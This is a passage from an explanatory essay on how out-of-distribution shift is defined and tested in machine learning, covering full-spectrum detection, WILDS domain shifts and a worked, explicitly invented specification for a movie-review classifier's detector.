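- "near-OOD" images show new classes that look similar to the training data;
- "far-OOD" images differ greatly in both content and appearance.

If the training data is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, then photographs of house numbers are covariate-shifted ID, pictures of clothing are near-OOD, and photographs of places are far-OOD. A detector that flags anything unfamiliar will wrongly flag the house numbers. Suppose it ranks 90% of pairs correctly when comparing MNIST digits with new classes, but only 50% when comparing house numbers with new classes. Adding as many house numbers to the test as there are MNIST digits then lowers its AUROC from 90% to 70%.

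Their most realistic benchmark uses a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. X-rays from other hospitals or machines count as covariate-shifted ID, while bone X-rays and CT images count as near-OOD. This split matches what a hospital might want, but the test changes more than the source of the images. About half of the training images show positive cases, while all 375 covariate-shifted images do. The category for CT images is also debatable, because a CT image can show the same disease as an X-ray, so someone still has to decide whether a different type of scan is a new class or a new style.

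Computer vision researchers have taken up the idea. Zhang and colleagues included full-spectrum tests in OpenOOD v1.5 and found them challenging for current detectors. Even MOS, the method with the smallest drop, fell from an AUROC of 72.85% in the standard test to 66.17%. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) proposes a method for the same problem. Text research has been slower to adopt this approach. In 2023, both Chen and colleagues and Baran and colleagues still counted IMDB reviews as OOD for a detector trained on SST-2, although under the full-spectrum rule the detector should accept them.

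### Defining a shift by metadata

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) defines shifts by recorded facts about the data, such as which hospital took an image or which customer wrote a review. Its ten datasets include one of about 540,000 Amazon reviews by 2,586 reviewers and one of 448,000 online comments grouped by the demographic identities they mention.

They call each group a domain *d* with its own distribution *P*<sub>d</sub>, and describe the training and test data as mixtures:

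$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d$$

The weights *q* are each domain's share of the data. In "domain generalization", the test domains have zero weight in training, as when a model is trained on reviews by some people and tested on reviews by others. In "subpopulation shift", every test domain occurs in training, but the shares differ between training and test.

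For subpopulation shift, Koh and colleagues normally report the result for the worst domain. Suppose 90% of reviews are about documentaries and 10% are about horror films, and a classifier labels 95% of the first group and 60% of the second correctly. Its average accuracy is 91.5%, which hides the failure on horror films. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* cites a real case, in which a standard model's accuracy on the WILDS comments drops 34.2% from the average to the worst demographic group.

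Koh and colleagues chose shifts that matter in real applications, substantially reduce performance, and leave developers some way to improve it. As with BOSS, the main benchmark omits changes that models already handle because of the second condition. An appendix describes several of these, including changes of Amazon product category and Yelp reviewer in sentiment classification, so a change of subject or author does not always reduce performance much.

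WILDS has become a common source of datasets. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses several of them as image and text examples. Development seems to have slowed, though. The only update on the WILDS website is version 2.0, which added unlabelled data to eight datasets. As of April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, had recorded 129 copies of the code repository by other developers, but no changes to the code since January 2024.

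Metadata make a split easy to reproduce, but they don't prove that the named property caused a drop in performance. For example, reviewers may differ in what they buy as well as in how they write. The Stanford AI Lab introduction to WILDS reports that some performance disparities had causes other than distribution shift.

The three proposals leave different gaps.

| Item | GenBench | Full-spectrum detection | WILDS |
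|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Names the training stage | One training dataset | A mixture of domains |
| Unit | Not specified | One image | One input, with results grouped by domain |
| What changes | Type of shift, which may be assumed | Class or style | A recorded property |
| Response | Handle | Reject or handle | Handle |
| Frequency in use | Not specified | Not specified | Only the mixture in the test |

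### A specification for the movie-review classifier

A developer could combine these ideas for a movie-review classifier. Suppose a film website uses it to label reviews as positive or negative, and visitors can type anything into the review form. The figures below are invented.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Reference | English film reviews that express an opinion, from this website, in 2025 |
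| Unit | One text |
| What changes | Whether the text expresses an opinion and, separately, which website and kind of work it comes from |
| What stays fixed | Language, distribution of lengths and labelling rules |
| Response | Label any opinion about a film, book or other work, and send everything else to a person |
| Frequency | In 10,000 consecutive inputs, 8,800 film reviews, 1,000 reviews of other works, 190 texts about works without an opinion, and 10 unrelated texts |

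This specification separates a text's origin from the correct response to it. A review of a novel and a plot summary are both OOD, but the detector should reject only the plot summary.

To test the detector, the developer adds a second website, a bookshop, and collects 500 texts for each cell of this table.

| Website | Expresses an opinion (label) | Expresses no opinion (reject) |
|---|---|---|
| Film website | Film reviews by people whose reviews are not in the training data | Plot summaries and questions about films |
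| Bookshop | Reviews of novels | Plot summaries and questions about novels |

A conventional dataset pair might compare film reviews from the first website with plot summaries from the second. A detector that recognised only the website would score an AUROC of 100% on that pair. It would score 50% on the whole table, because each website supplies equal numbers of texts to accept and reject.

The developer also sorts the texts into length bands and, within each band, draws the same number for every cell. If this discards many texts, the developer should report how many, because the rest may be unusual. The same two people should label all the texts, so that the labelling rules don't differ between websites. A separate set of job applications and image captions can serve as a minimum check.

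Two trivial baselines would help interpret the results. One flags texts of unusual length and should have an AUROC of about 50% if the matching worked. The other rejects texts that contain none of 50 common opinion words, such as "boring" or "superb". If this word list scored 85%, a neural detector that scored 87% would add little.

Suppose the developer sets the threshold so that 95% of film reviews pass, and the detector gives these results.

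| Kind of input | Number per 10,000 | Correct response | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8,800 | Label | 5% | 440 |
| Reviews of other works | 1,000 | Label | 30% | 300 |
| Texts about works without an opinion | 190 | Reject | 60% | 114 |
| Unrelated texts | 10 | Reject | 100% | 10 |

The detector flags 864 texts, and only 124 (14%) of them correctly. If the developer had decided to reject reviews of other works, the detector would have flagged the same texts, but 424 (49%) of the flags would have been correct. Its apparent quality therefore depends heavily on what the developer decides to reject, not just on how the detector works.

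Averaging the detection rates for the two kinds of text the website wants to reject would also be misleading. The detector catches 60% of one kind and 100% of the other, an average of 80%. But the kind it always catches is rare, so it catches only 62% of all the texts it should reject.

The developer should also report how accurately the classifier labels reviews of novels. The decision to have the classifier handle these reviews assumes that it labels them well. If it labelled only 65% correctly, sending them to a person might be better, and the developer should then change the specification openly and repeat the test on new texts.

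### One definition or a stated target?

This specification would be useless for a translation system, and even another film website might want to reject book reviews. One could conclude that researchers should stop looking for a universal definition and instead state what each detector is supposed to catch, an alternative that Arora, Huang and He allowed.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, try to unite several areas of research under one definition. They treat adversarial examples, new domains and data without misleading cues as different kinds of covariate shift. This is useful because it encourages researchers to test a method on all three. They point out that methods designed for one kind sometimes improve performance on another and sometimes reduce it.

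But their definition does not settle how to classify particular changes. They call a misspelling of "wonderful" a semantic shift because it creates an unseen word. Arora, Huang and He classify random spelling errors in entailment data as background shift because the errors don't affect the correct answer. Both choices are sensible, but the first is based on the features a model uses and the second on the features that determine the label.

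Some distinctions also make sense only for certain tasks. *Logic, inference, understanding*, a paper on models that judge entailment, separates generalising to new wording from learning general properties of inference. For example, a model might recognise new synonyms but fail to learn that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. This distinction has no obvious equivalent in sentiment classification.

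Yu and colleagues give a more basic reason for stating targets. No model can generalise to test data completely unlike its training data, and one model will struggle to handle every reasonable shift at once. They recommend finding out where a model works and fails, which requires assumptions about the type and degree of shift.

Researchers can state simply what "out-of-domain" means in their test, without relying on a general theory of domains. For *GENTLE*, Aoyama, Behzad and colleagues (2023) built a test set from eight unusual kinds of English text, including poetry, medical notes and mathematical proofs. They chose material as different as possible from GUM, a reference corpus with 12 other genres, and annotated it under the same scheme. They also reported how the texts differ. Sentences average 7.65 tokens in course syllabuses and 20.16 in GUM, and 24% of the tokens in mathematical proofs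 never occur in GUM, compared with 5% in threat letters.

The documentation also makes weaknesses easier to find. Aoyama and colleagues took nearly every genre from a single source, so a parser's errors on dictionary entries may come from Wiktionary's format rather than the genre. The set has only 26 documents, and animals appear often in its poetry because of one poem, Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

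The main danger of stated targets is that authors can choose them to suit their results. A researcher whose detector fails on new classes could say afterwards that it was only meant to detect new styles. Writing down the target before running the detector would prevent this. Results would also be hard to compare if every paper used its own terms, so a common form would still be useful, such as the GenBench card with added entries for the unit, the correct response and the expected frequency. Researchers seem more likely to agree on what papers must state than on which texts are OOD.

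### Inputs that nobody foresaw

More seriously, a narrow specification can leave out inputs nobody predicted, which are part of the reason people want OOD detection. Arora, Huang and He mention medical chatbots that might encounter new disease variants. A developer who tests a chatbot only on known diseases absent from its training data could meet the specification and still miss a new variant.

Boglioni and colleagues found evidence that success on one shift may not carry over to another. They fine-tuned language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on either SNLI or MNLI, and tested each model on seven other datasets. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, was right on 86.0% of MNLI pairs but 49.7% of PAWS pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

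They then asked whether improvements on different OOD datasets tend to occur together. A model that gets better at its training task may improve on all of them, so they removed this common effect. At each checkpoint *t* during training, they calculated

$$e_t^{d}=s_t^{d}-f^{d}\big(s_t^{\text{ID}}\big),\qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2}=\text{corr}\big(e^{d_1},e^{d_2}\big)$$

Here *s*<sub>t</sub><sup>d</sup> is the score on OOD dataset *d*, and *f*<sup>d</sup> predicts that score from the ID score. If a model is predicted to get 70% on RTE and 60% on HANS but gets 74% and 57%, its values of *e* are 4 and −3. If these two values usually have opposite signs, their correlation ρ is negative.

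Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern. A pair of datasets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and larger models did not consistently have stronger correlations. OLMo2's scores fluctuated much less during training than OPT's, so some of OLMo2's correlations may reflect little more than noise. The study also covers only entailment data and models with up to 32 billion parameters. Still, its results do not support the idea that one well-chosen OOD test can replace the others.

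A specification can cover more texts than its tests include. The movie-review detector should reject every text that expresses no opinion, including ones the developer never imagined. The plot summaries and questions are only a sample of these texts. To make the sample less predictable, someone outside the project could collect more texts that express no opinion and keep them hidden until the detector is finished. The developer should report results on all such texts separately, because they don't represent normal use.

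After release, people could also read a random sample of the texts that the detector accepted. In the invented example, the detector accepts 9,136 of 10,000 inputs, and 76 of the accepted inputs express no opinion. A sample of 200 would contain none of those 76 about 19% of the time, so the developer would have to keep checking.
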